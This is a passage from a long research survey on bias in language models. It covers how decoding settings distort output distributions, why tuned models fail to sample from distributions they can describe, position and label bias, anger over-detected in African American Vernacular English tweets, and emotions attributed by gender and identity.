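2. After "the", the two most probable words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. After "a", they have 0.1 each, and one of them is "fence".
3. The four surviving sentences therefore have probabilities of 0.18, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01 under the original model, which sum to 0.26.
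4. Rescaling once, at the end, would give "The cat sat on a fence" a probability of 0.01/0.26, or 0.038.
5. Real top-k sampling rescales at each step. The probability of "a" becomes 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and that of "fence" becomes 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The sentence now has a probability of 0.125, more than three times as high.

Local normalization distortion is the ratio between these two results. If $Z_t$ is the total probability of the tokens that the procedure keeps at step $t$, the locally rescaled probability of a text $y$ is

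$$q(y) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Z_t}.$$

A small $Z_t$ raises the probability of the text. In the example, the two words kept after "a" have a total probability of only 0.2, compared with 0.8 after "the". Top-k sampling therefore favours texts that contain points where the model spreads its probability over many words.

Top-p sampling limits the effect at each step because it always keeps at least $p$ of the probability. With $p = 0.9$, $Z_t$ lies between 0.9 and 1, so a single step can change the relative weight of two texts by at most 11%, compared with a factor of four at the second step of the example. Kempton and Burrell found a large distortion for top-k and temperature sampling but a much smaller one for top-p. They argue that this explains why top-k sampling gives a worse balance of quality and diversity.

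They call the distortion a fundamental defect, but whether it creates a social bias depends on what is being counted. The original model starts with "the" three times as often as with "a". Ordinary top-k sampling preserves that ratio, while rescaling once at the end, which is theoretically cleaner, would change it to 12 to 1. If the two words were "he" and "she", someone counting pronouns would find no distortion with ordinary top-k sampling and a large one with rescaling at the end. The distortion from ordinary top-k sampling matters for comparisons between complete sentences, such as how often a model gives a particular description of a person.

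### Agreement with stereotypes in newer models

Decoding still affects some measures of bias in newer models. Pandey and Chhetri (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, with more than 2,400 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped English sentences about gender, ethnicity, caste and religion in Nepal. They measured explicit agreement by having each model rate how much it agreed with each sentence, from 0 to 100, and counting how often the stereotype scored higher. They measured implicit bias by giving the model the first six tokens of the stereotyped sentence and checking which of the two sentences its continuation resembled more.

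On 405 of the pairs, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased explicit agreement from 36% to 43%, and raising $p$ from 0.3 to 1 increased it from 36.4% to 41.4%. Stereotyped completions stayed between 74.0% and 75.5% at every setting.

Pandey and Chhetri conclude that randomness amplifies explicit bias. But random variation in the two ratings pushes the share of pairs in which a model prefers the stereotype towards 50%, whatever its underlying preference. Since models preferred the stereotype in fewer than half of the pairs, noise alone would raise that share. It would also raise the average margin in the pairs where they preferred the stereotype, which grew from 25 to 27 points. People who use the model at that temperature do get the higher rate, but it may not reflect a stronger leaning towards stereotypes.

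The stability of the completions is harder to interpret, because the similarity measure compares words and ignores their order. One pair is "In Nepal, Dalits are not allowed to enter temples" and "In Nepal, temples welcome all castes". A continuation that says Dalits are now allowed to enter temples shares more words with the first sentence, so it would probably count as stereotyped. The measure may mostly reflect the topic of a continuation, which decoding settings rarely change. The published rule, which requires a similarity above 0.7, also cannot produce the published rates. The average similarity was about 0.22, so at most 32% of completions could have passed.

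### Models that describe a distribution but cannot sample from it

Changing the temperature has little effect if the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. At a temperature of 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B, so it was responding to the percentages rather than favouring a letter. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

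The same model could describe the right distribution when asked. Over five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call, but only 0.03 when it wrote out the probabilities or a list of examples. Asking it to reason step by step or follow a sampling algorithm helped very little. Asking for the distribution is essentially the method Zhang and colleagues proposed for getting more varied creative writing.

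Decoding cannot repair this, because the temperature cannot be set high enough. On some tasks, the scores of GPT-4o's two most probable answers differed by 14, which gives the second answer odds of about one in 1.2 million at a temperature of 1. Temperature divides this difference, and a 70/30 split needs a result of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, so the temperature would have to be $14/0.85 \approx 17$. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, which would still leave the second answer with less than 0.1% of the probability. Even the smallest measured difference, 3.75, would need a temperature of 4.4.

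Post-training appears to cause much of the problem. Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a separate set of five targets:

| Model | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 0.54 |
| OLMo 2, base | 0.24 |
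| OLMo 2, after SFT | 0.32 |
| OLMo 2, after DPO | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2, after reinforcement learning | 0.44 |

The error rose after DPO, as one would expect if preference training sharpens a model's probabilities, but SFT had already raised it. Mistral's error more than doubled after post-training that its developers describe as SFT without reinforcement learning. By contrast, further pretraining on code left Qwen2.5 about as accurate as its base model.

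Jang and colleagues also calculated the difference between a base model's parameters and those of its tuned version, then added only part of that difference to the base model. The more they added, the further the answers moved from the target. This links the failure to the tuning update more directly than comparing finished models does, but it does not show which examples or rewards were responsible. The base models also sampled poorly, and failed on two of the five targets.

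The failure matters for anyone who uses a model to simulate a group of people. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys as 100 different people. In one test, they repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, and 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. The distance between the pooled answers and the real survey results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model described the distribution in a single call. A model asked to play ten annotators would probably also repeat the most likely emotion where real annotators would disagree, but the researchers did not test this.

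Varying the prompt reduced the distance more than varying the temperature did. When the researchers randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description, the distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36. They do not know why reordering the options changes an otherwise fixed answer.

### Answers limited to one label or option

When a model must answer with a single label or letter, its answer can depend on the label's wording and position as well as its meaning. If "happy" appeared far more often than "elated" in its training data, the model is likely to give "happy" a higher probability before it is given a message. According to *TriCalRAG* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that label frequency and the order of the prompt can influence predictions. They proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which estimates each label's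 prior, the probability the model gives it when there is nothing to judge.

*Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) applies this method by replacing the text with "N/A" and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If $p_{\text{null}}(k)$ is the resulting probability of label $k$, the corrected probability is

$$p_{\text{corr}}(k) \propto \frac{p(k)}{p_{\text{null}}(k)}.$$

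Suppose that, when the input is "N/A", the model in the opening example assigns a probability of 50% to anger, 20% to sadness and 30% to joy. Dividing the example's probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 by these priors gives 0.90, 1.50 and 0.83. After rescaling, anger has 28%, sadness 46% and joy 26%, so greedy decoding now picks "sadness". With logarithms, the correction subtracts the log prior from the log probability. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this subtractive form for two labels and averages the prior over three empty inputs, because any single input could have its own associations.

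Labels of several tokens need another adjustment, because a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which usually shrinks as the label gets longer. A model could choose "angry" over "pleasantly surprised" merely because "angry" is shorter. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) adjusts each label's probability for length before dividing it by the prior.

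These corrections can remove useful information too. If most messages in a collection are angry, a prior that favours anger may be partly justified. Batch calibration, an alternative that *TriCalRAG* also tests, estimates the prior from the model's average prediction over a batch of unlabelled texts. If 70% of those texts are angry, the method would treat part of that majority as bias.

The order of options had a large effect on models' choices in some recent tests. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on opinion questions with several options. The models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. When the models compared two items, their choice depended on the order in 30% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen. The tests used a temperature of 0, which can turn a slight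 preference into a constant one because the model always picks the most probable next word (greedy decoding). If a model gives the first of three options a probability of 36% and the others 32% each, it picks the first every time.

Larger models have less position bias, according to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. Adding five worked examples increased it in some models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, possibly because the correct answers in the examples were unevenly distributed among the answer letters.

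An uneven spread of answers does not by itself prove position bias. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as in an even spread. The developers then asked each question in three orders and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, a gain of four questions. The system still chose D 20 times. Only four of its answers were wrong, so D was correct for at least 16 questions, and much of the apparent preference for D reflected where the correct answers were.

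The option letters also affect where models place the correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C, while almost all models used D too rarely. When the researchers removed the letters, the correct answer moved towards the first position. A test that changes only the order of the options, or only their letters, can therefore miss part of the effect.

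### Separating a decoding effect from a learned one

The most direct method is to read the model's probabilities first and then vary the decoding settings. If $r$ is the reference share of an answer, $p$ the model's probability and $q$ its share in the generated answers, the total bias splits into two parts:

$$q - r = (p - r) + (q - p).$$

The first part comes from the model's probabilities and the second from decoding. Suppose that 40% of annotators see anger in the opening example and the model gives anger a probability of 45%. Greedy decoding always chooses anger, so it overstates anger by 60 percentage points, 5 from the model and 55 from decoding. With plain sampling, only the 5 points would remain.

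Longer texts have too many possible versions to list all their probabilities, so researchers can instead generate many texts at a temperature of 1, without top-k or top-p limits, and use the result to estimate $p$. With 200 texts, the margin of error for a share near 45% is about 7 percentage points. Researchers can then change one decoding setting at a time while keeping the prompt, text length and classifier fixed. Decoding settings made little difference to women's share in the OLMo texts that Thaler and colleagues studied, so the imbalance in those texts came almost entirely from the model's probabilities.

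In the 70/30 task of Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered A every time even with plain sampling, so the whole 30-point excess came from the model's probabilities rather than from decoding. The first-option rates of Huang and colleagues cannot be separated into these two sources because they come only from runs at a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding). Reading the options' probabilities in each order would show whether those models strongly prefer the first option or greedy decoding exaggerated a small preference.

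## Anger read into African American Vernacular English

The anger in a message can only be judged by how people read it, and people from different communities may read it differently. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) ran seven emotion-recognition systems on tweets from Los Angeles. They therefore had only African American annotators fluent in AAVE label the emotions in the AAVE-heavy tweets. Relative to those labels, the four most accurate systems wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in AAVE-heavy tweets as in the rest.

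### Scoring a tweet for dialect

The researchers started with geotagged tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. They dropped very short tweets and those with links, which left 2.7 million. Few people write purely in one dialect, so they gave each tweet a score for dialect density, the concentration of AAVE features in a text. Their software looked for 15 features, including these:

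- habitual "be", which marks a repeated action ("I be out every Friday")
- completive "done", which marks a finished one ("she done left already")
- a missing form of "to be" ("She a nurse")
- "ain't" and its spelling variants
- regional slang and abbreviations, such as "finna" and "iono"

They rescaled each feature $f_j$ so that its lowest value in the data became 0 and its highest became 1, then took the average for each tweet $t$:

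$$\mathrm{DDM}(t) = \frac{1}{15} \sum_{j=1}^{15} f_j(t).$$

The score matched the city's demographics fairly well. It correlated at 0.68 with the African American share of the neighbourhood a tweet came from, and at −0.66 with the white share.

Tweets with a score of at least 0.07 counted as high-density. This is a low bar, since a single feature at full strength contributes 0.067. Two of the 15 features involve profanity: the n-word, and "ass" used as a kind of pronoun or intensifier ("I divorced his ass"). Linguists have described both as part of AAVE, but counting them towards the score builds extra profanity into the high-density group. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from swearing as well as from grammar.

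### Labels from three AAVE speakers

Annotators rated 875 tweets, about half of them high-density, for joy, love, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. A rating of 1 meant that the emotion was absent, 2 that it was slightly present and 3 that it was strong. Three annotators were African American AAVE speakers, whom the researchers call the ingroup. The other nine, the outgroup, did not speak AAVE. (The paper's introduction gives the total as 11 and its methods section as 12.)

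Labels for high-density tweets were based only on the ingroup's ratings, while labels for the other tweets used everyone's. Because only three of the twelve annotators were ingroup members, a majority vote would often have discarded their reading. Dorn and colleagues call the results "silver" labels instead of the usual "gold" because three people cannot represent a whole community.

The anger labels are among the more dependable ones. Ingroup annotators agreed on anger with a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 among outgroup annotators. Sadness was much harder to label consistently. Ingroup annotators gave opposite ratings (absent and strong) on 42 high-density tweets, and 26 of those cases involved sadness.

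Four of the paper's authors also served as annotators. Two authors describe themselves as Black AAVE speakers, so up to two of the three ingroup annotators may have known what the study was testing.

One or two people labelled each high-density tweet, while an average of 3.4 labelled each low-density tweet. The paper describes two rules for combining ratings, and this difference affects them in opposite ways. Under the first, an emotion counts as present if at least one annotator rates it "strong". If each annotator has a 20% chance of rating a borderline tweet as strongly angry, the tweet gets the anger label 36% of the time with two annotators and 49% with three. More borderline tweets in the high-density group would then be labelled "not angry", and a model that detected their anger would be marked as giving a false positive. The second rule takes the most common rating and counts the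 emotion as present if "absent" and "strong" tie, which makes the anger label more likely with two annotators than with three. It is therefore hard to say whether the labelling procedure made the gap between dialects look larger or smaller.

### False anger and missed joy

The false positive rate for anger is the share of tweets without anger in their silver labels that a model labels angry. The table covers the four most accurate systems. Each ratio is the rate on high-density tweets divided by the rate on low-density ones.

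| Model | Anger, ratio | Anger, average rate | Disgust, ratio | Disgust, average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8 | 12% | 2.9 | 15% |
| Latimer | 2.6 | 11% | 2.3 | 16% |
| RobertaGo | 2.3 | 15% | 2.5 | 2% |
| SpanEmo | 2.3 | 37% | no rise reported | – |

SpanEmo and RobertaGo are older, smaller classifiers built for emotion recognition. SpanEmo's false positive rate for anger rose from 25% on low-density tweets to 60% on high-density ones. GPT-4o-mini had the largest ratio between the two rates but made far fewer errors. If its average of 12% covers all tweets without anger, its rates were roughly 7% on low-density tweets and 20% on high-density ones.

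SpanEmo's 60% is partly due to the low threshold the researchers chose. The classifier gives each emotion a score between 0 and 1, and they counted an emotion as present if it scored at least 0.05. At that threshold, SpanEmo caught 91% of the angry tweets, but about half of its anger labels were wrong. A higher threshold would have lowered both false positive rates, but it might have raised or lowered the ratio between them.

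The researchers left Llama 3.1 out of the comparison of errors because it was too inaccurate, so the study cannot show whether Llama has the same bias. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o-mini, and it found only about a quarter of the angry tweets. The researchers also left out a small DeepSeek model and a system based on a word list.

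The pattern was reversed for joy. GPT-4o-mini missed joy four times as often in high-density tweets as in low-density ones, Latimer 3.5 times as often and SpanEmo 1.8 times. The models wrongly labelled tweets as joyful more often when the tweets were low-density. A company that used such a model to track customers' moods would therefore judge AAVE speakers to be angrier and less happy than their own community would.

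Latimer is a commercial model built on GPT and fine-tuned on folk tales, oral histories and grassroots publications. Dorn and colleagues take its slightly smaller ratios as evidence that inclusive fine-tuning makes a model fairer. A drop from 2.8 to 2.6 on a few hundred tweets is weak evidence for this, especially since Latimer was also slightly less accurate overall.

### What outsiders and models responded to

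Outgroup annotators saw less anger in the AAVE tweets than ingroup annotators did, contrary to what one might expect. Ingroup annotators marked every emotion more often in both kinds of tweet, except for disgust in the high-density tweets, which outgroup annotators marked more often. Dorn and colleagues suggest that outsiders may miss emotion in ambiguous texts.

The outgroup labelled fewer tweets as angry than the ingroup did, which complicates the idea that models learn false anger from outsiders' labels. A model that copied the outgroup exactly would also label fewer tweets as angry, although it could still label the wrong ones. The models did, however, generally agree more with the outgroup than with the ingroup on anger, joy and disgust, though they agreed more with the ingroup on love.

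To find out which dialect features in a tweet predicted its emotion labels, the researchers fitted a linear regression for each emotion and each annotator or model. They left out three features that depended on another language model's probabilities. The table gives the average size of the statistically significant coefficients across emotions.

| Feature | Ingroup | Outgroup | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
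| N-word | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| "Ass" as pronoun or intensifier | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Completive "done" mattered most for the ingroup, at 0.29. For the outgroup and the models, the two profane features mattered most, followed by verbs without the standard "-s" ending.

A plausible explanation is that outsiders and models treat profanity as hostile even when it is playful. Linguists who study African American speech describe a practice called augmentation, in which speakers add words to a phrase to make it more entertaining. "Get out of bed" might become "Get your lazy behind out of bed". A reader unfamiliar with the practice could easily mistake the added words for contempt.

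The regressions only partly support this explanation. They predict a model's labels rather than its errors, and averaging only the significant coefficients makes each feature look more influential than it is. Profanity and dialect features explained 27% of the variance in SpanEmo's anger labels, 26% in the outgroup's and 20% in the ingroup's, but only 17% in GPT-4o-mini's, even though GPT-4o-mini had the largest ratio of false anger. Comparing false positive rates on high-density tweets with and without profanity would test the explanation more directly.

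### Anger by neighbourhood

Dorn and colleagues also ran the cheaper models on all 2.7 million tweets and averaged the results by neighbourhood. The models tended to find more anger in tweets from neighbourhoods with more African American residents (median correlation 0.27), and slightly less joy (−0.10). The share of white residents correlated at −0.51 with anger and 0.27 with joy. GPT-4o-mini and Latimer were too expensive to run on more than 2,500 tweets, so these figures come from the other models, including the inaccurate Llama 3.1.

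These correlations are weaker evidence than the labelled sample. Nobody labelled the 2.7 million tweets by hand, so the models might have detected more anger in some neighbourhoods because residents expressed more of it. A correlation of 0.27 also means that the African American share accounts for only about 7% of the variation in detected anger between neighbourhoods. Anger was more closely related to the white share, which accounts for 26%, so the pattern probably involves other groups too. Los Angeles has a large Latino population, and Dorn and colleagues suggest studying Chicano English next.

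Researchers have used emotion models on social media posts to estimate well-being in different places. A model that reads anger into African American Vernacular English, whatever the cause, would show more anger in Los Angeles's Black neighbourhoods even if residents of every neighbourhood were equally angry.

### The same message in two dialects

Real tweets in AAVE differ from other tweets in topic and tone as well as dialect. Another line of research controls for topic and tone by giving a model two versions of one text that differ only in dialect. This method adapts the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character.

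*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to language models. The researchers put AAVE tweets and their standard English translations into prompts such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and compared the probabilities of various adjectives coming next. None of these prompts mentioned race. Tweets that were not translations of each other gave similar results. For GPT-4, the five adjectives most strongly associated with AAVE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the top five were all positive, including "passionate" and "intelligent".

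Each AAVE feature tested, whether grammatical, such as habitual "be", or a spelling, such as "-in" for "-ing", had an effect on its own. A higher density of features produced stronger stereotypes. Control experiments suggested that the models were not simply reacting to any dialect or to any departure from standard English. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, models chose conviction 68.7% of the time when those words were in AAVE and 62.1% when they were in standard English.

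*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in texts with no obvious emotional content. The study paired 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations, and had ten models assign adjectives to the two writers. Almost without exception, the models linked dialect writers with words such as "temperamental" and "moody", and standard German writers with "calm" and "composed". German surveys have found that people hold the same stereotype about Bavarian and Saxon.

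Bui and colleagues tested whether errors alone could explain the bias by replacing the dialect version with standard German full of random errors. For every trait except friendliness, the bias was weaker with the errors than with real dialect. Larger models in the same family usually had a stronger bias. The adjectives describe a writer's character, so the study does not show that models label a particular Bavarian sentence as angry.

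*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) is the most direct recent test of anger. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration and made an AAVE version of each by applying nine grammatical changes, none of which adds profanity. Nineteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, then labelled each message as angry or not. All 19 labelled the AAVE versions angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points, and the gap was statistically significant in nine models. Eighteen also rated the AAVE versions as more toxic.

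This result makes it unlikely that profanity explains everything Dorn and colleagues found. The test also needs no human labels, because it compares the model's answers to the AAVE and standard versions. But the comparison is valid only if the two versions express equal anger. One of the nine changes is using "real" to strengthen an adjective, which might add emotion, and versions produced by rule may not sound natural to AAVE speakers. All the original messages were tense, so the test cannot show how models judge cheerful or neutral ones.

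Törnberg's procedure may have enlarged the gap in two ways. He set the temperature to 0 wherever possible, which can exaggerate small differences in probability, and he presented the messages in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can show more bias when they see both dialects together. Three models rated each tweet in 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 for 12 traits, including aggression and calmness. They rated AAVE tweets as more aggressive, and the differences between dialects generally grew when the two versions appeared side by side. With Llama models, however, this increase was inconsistent unless the prompt also named the dialects.

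Between January and March 2026, Törnberg tested models from 2025 and earlier, and the three models in the study by Kondapally and colleagues are older still. Neither study covers models released later in 2026. The anger gap is unlikely to be limited to the older systems in the Los Angeles study, because models from nine organisations show it too. However, the 19 models share much of their training text, so their results are not fully independent.

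### Where the false anger could come from

Dorn and colleagues tested how models' labels relate to dialect features and to the labels of two groups of annotators. They suggest that models over-detect anger in AAVE because their training text reflects dominant norms, but this is an inference, since they did not examine any model's training data.

The best-documented source of this bias is the labels in training data. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that were widely used to train toxicity classifiers. In one, the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAVE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on those labels wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAVE tweets, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. A public toxicity tool gave "I saw him yesterday" a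 toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

Sap and colleagues then varied what annotators knew about the writer, collecting new labels for 1,351 tweets, five per tweet in each condition. Without extra information, annotators said in 42.5% of cases that an AAVE tweet could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the likely dialect and asked annotators to consider it, and to 30.1% when the instructions drew attention to the author's likely race. The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know about the writer. It does not show which labels are more accurate, because three quarters of the annotators were white and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

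Anger and offensiveness are different judgements, and in Los Angeles outgroup annotators saw less anger than ingroup annotators did. There is therefore good evidence that labelling practices bias models' judgements of toxicity, some evidence that they bias judgements of disgust, and little that they bias judgements of anger.

A second source of bias is the pretraining corpus, where AAVE is scarce and may often be misrepresented. Annotators recruited by Deas and colleagues judged that 51% of C4 texts with AAVE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those texts did not seem to be written by a person, and others were company posts that imitated the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the documents that a classifier identified as AAVE shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics. A model trained on AAVE mainly through lyrics and imitations could learn to associate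 the dialect with boasting and conflict.

Hofmann and colleagues also blame the corpus, pointing to web pages that parody AAVE. They argue that filters and human feedback remove open racism because developers know to look for it, while prejudice about dialect goes unnoticed. They compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which had been trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to +2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group, but stayed at about −1 when only the dialect differed. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the prejudice was there before preference training.

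Preference labels may still add to the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on matched texts in AAVE and mainstream English. All 17 were worse at predicting people's preferences in AAVE, by an average of four percentage points, and the difference was significant for 12. However, the paper did not test judgements of emotion. SpanEmo, a classifier with no preference training, had the highest rate of false anger, so preference labels cannot be the whole explanation.

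To separate these routes, researchers would have to retrain a model. For example, they could train one emotion classifier on ingroup labels and an identical one on outgroup labels, then compare their errors on new tweets. Kondapally and colleagues ran a related experiment to reduce the bias rather than find its origin. They fine-tuned models to give the AAVE version of a tweet the same ratings that the original model had given the standard version. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but not consistently when both versions appeared together. The method also treats the model's ratings of standard English as correct, so it would train the model to rate both dialects alike, but not to match how AAVE speakers themselves read the tweet.

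## Emotions assigned by gender, religion and other identities

Another way to test a model's judgements of emotion is to keep an event the same and change only who experiences it. If the model's answer changes, the person's identity must have caused the change. The best-known study of this kind found that models tend to attribute anger to men and sadness to women. Later studies found many other differences between groups, but their tasks varied, and a difference that is clearly an error in one task can be reasonable in another.

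### Angry men and sad women

In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 to take the role of a man or a woman. They gave each model 7,586 events, one at a time, such as "When I had a serious argument with a dear person", and asked for the main emotion it would feel. The events came from ISEAR, an international survey in which about 3,000 people described situations where they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. The researchers used three wordings of the role, which made 113,790 prompts per gender across the five models.

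| Emotion | Answers as a man | Answers as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 (11.6%) | 7,042 (6.2%) |
| Fear | 10,604 (9.3%) | 12,589 (11.1%) |
| Frustration | 9,419 (8.3%) | 5,990 (5.3%) |
| Sadness | 6,886 (6.1%) | 10,635 (9.3%) |
| Joy | 4,415 (3.9%) | 6,520 (5.7%) |
| Pride | 3,275 (2.9%) | 1,392 (1.2%) |

All five models showed a gender bias, but its size varied. Llama 2 70B answered "anger" 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman, while Mistral had the smallest differences between the two. When the answer as a man was anger, the answer as a woman was also anger in 53% of cases. In the rest, it was often sadness, fear or hurt.

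These counts do not show how far the role changed the models' probabilities, because the researchers used greedy decoding, which can exaggerate small differences.

To find out whether the pattern reflected real experience, the researchers had Llama 2 13B choose among the survey's seven emotions and compared its choices with the respondents' own labels. Answering as a man, the model chose "anger" for 93% of the events that respondents had labelled "anger", but only 51% of its "anger" answers were correct. It therefore chose "anger" 1.8 times as often as the respondents did (93% ÷ 51%). Answering as a woman, it chose "anger" only 0.6 times as often as the respondents did, but "sadness" 2.1 times as often.

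The model clearly exaggerated, but ISEAR cannot show how men and women would react to the same event. The survey asked for examples of each of seven emotions, so the emotions are about equally common, and each event has only one respondent. A survey that gave the same events to men and women would be a better reference.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

| Task | Typical question | What counts as an error |
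|---|---|---|
| Naming the emotion in a text | Which emotion does this post express? | A label that differs from the writer's own, or from that of informed readers |
| Predicting what a described person feels | How does this woman feel? | A prediction that differs from her own report, or from how people usually react |
| Answering as a person | You are a woman. What would you feel? | A range of answers that differs from that of real women |

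When a model names the emotion in a text, its answer can be checked against a reference label for that text. Men and women may express different emotions, but that difference alone does not explain why a model would make more mistakes about one group.

In the other two tasks, identity can be useful information. If surveys found that women were more often afraid than men when walking home at night, a model that used this fact would predict emotions more accurately on average. But it could still exaggerate the difference. Suppose 55% of men and 45% of women would react to some event with anger, and everyone else with sadness. A model that always picks the more likely emotion would predict anger for every man and sadness for every woman, turning a real gap of 10 percentage points into one of 100.

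### Emotions missed in men's writing

The largest study of the naming task found a gender gap even though the models were not given the writers' gender. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where users tag each post with their mood. They tested word lists, trained classifiers and nine open-weight language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. All the tools confused positive and negative moods more often in men's posts, and all the language models also called men's emotional posts neutral more often.

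Such a gap can make groups seem to differ when they don't. If a classifier misses 30% of women's sad posts and 37% of men's, it finds 70% of the women's and 63% of the men's. Women would then seem 11% sadder than equally sad men. Smirnov and colleagues calculated this false difference for every combination of model and mood tag. It exceeded 10% in 48% of cases and reached about 50% in the worst case. On average, it was largest for "excited" (24%) and only 4% to 5% for "annoyed", "frustrated" and "angry".

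Men's anger was therefore slightly under-detected. This does not contradict the role-playing results, because the language models only had to label posts as positive, negative or neutral. A model that mistook a man's sadness for anger would still have correctly labelled the post negative.

Human readers also find men's texts harder to judge. In another dataset, annotators guessed the emotion behind 1,001 event descriptions with the emotion word removed. They were wrong 27.8% of the time for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. Classifiers may therefore learn the gap from annotators' labels, but men may also put fewer emotional clues into their writing. As with AAVE, training identical classifiers on the two kinds of label would help separate these explanations.

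### Predicting how a described person feels

The "angry men" pattern did not appear in a study where models judged someone else's feelings. For *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 captions describing people in photographs and made a gender-swapped version of each. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, then chose the person's likely emotions from a list of 26.

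Only 4 of the 155 comparisons between men and women were statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the four involved anger or sadness. Independent tests would produce about eight such results by chance, so the study gives little support to its own conclusion that most of the models were biased. However, its test was not very sensitive, because it treated the men's and women's captions as separate samples. A test that used the matched pairs could have detected smaller shifts. The study also differed from *Angry Men, Sad Women* in its models, events and answer format, so the change of task may not explain the different result.

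Herbert and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in Mistral 7B, which originally had one significant difference between genders. Telling the model to disregard gender bias did not help, and adding a pair of examples that differed only in gender raised the number of significant differences to five. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 captions, each in a male and a female version with the same labels. This left no significant differences, and the sum of the 26 test statistics fell from about 23 to 8. Fine-tuning probably made the model treat the genders more alike, but there was little measured bias to remove.

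### A user profile in memory

Some assistants remember facts about their users, so the identity of the person asking can also affect an answer. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with questions about people other than the user, such as how Kevin feels when he gets an unexpected promotion. They added a user profile to the system prompt. Each profile had an advantaged version, with wealth and useful connections, and a disadvantaged one.

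This design makes errors easier to identify, because the user's background should not change how Kevin feels. Human annotators also helped remove nine of the 42 questions because the profile might reasonably matter in them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
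| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

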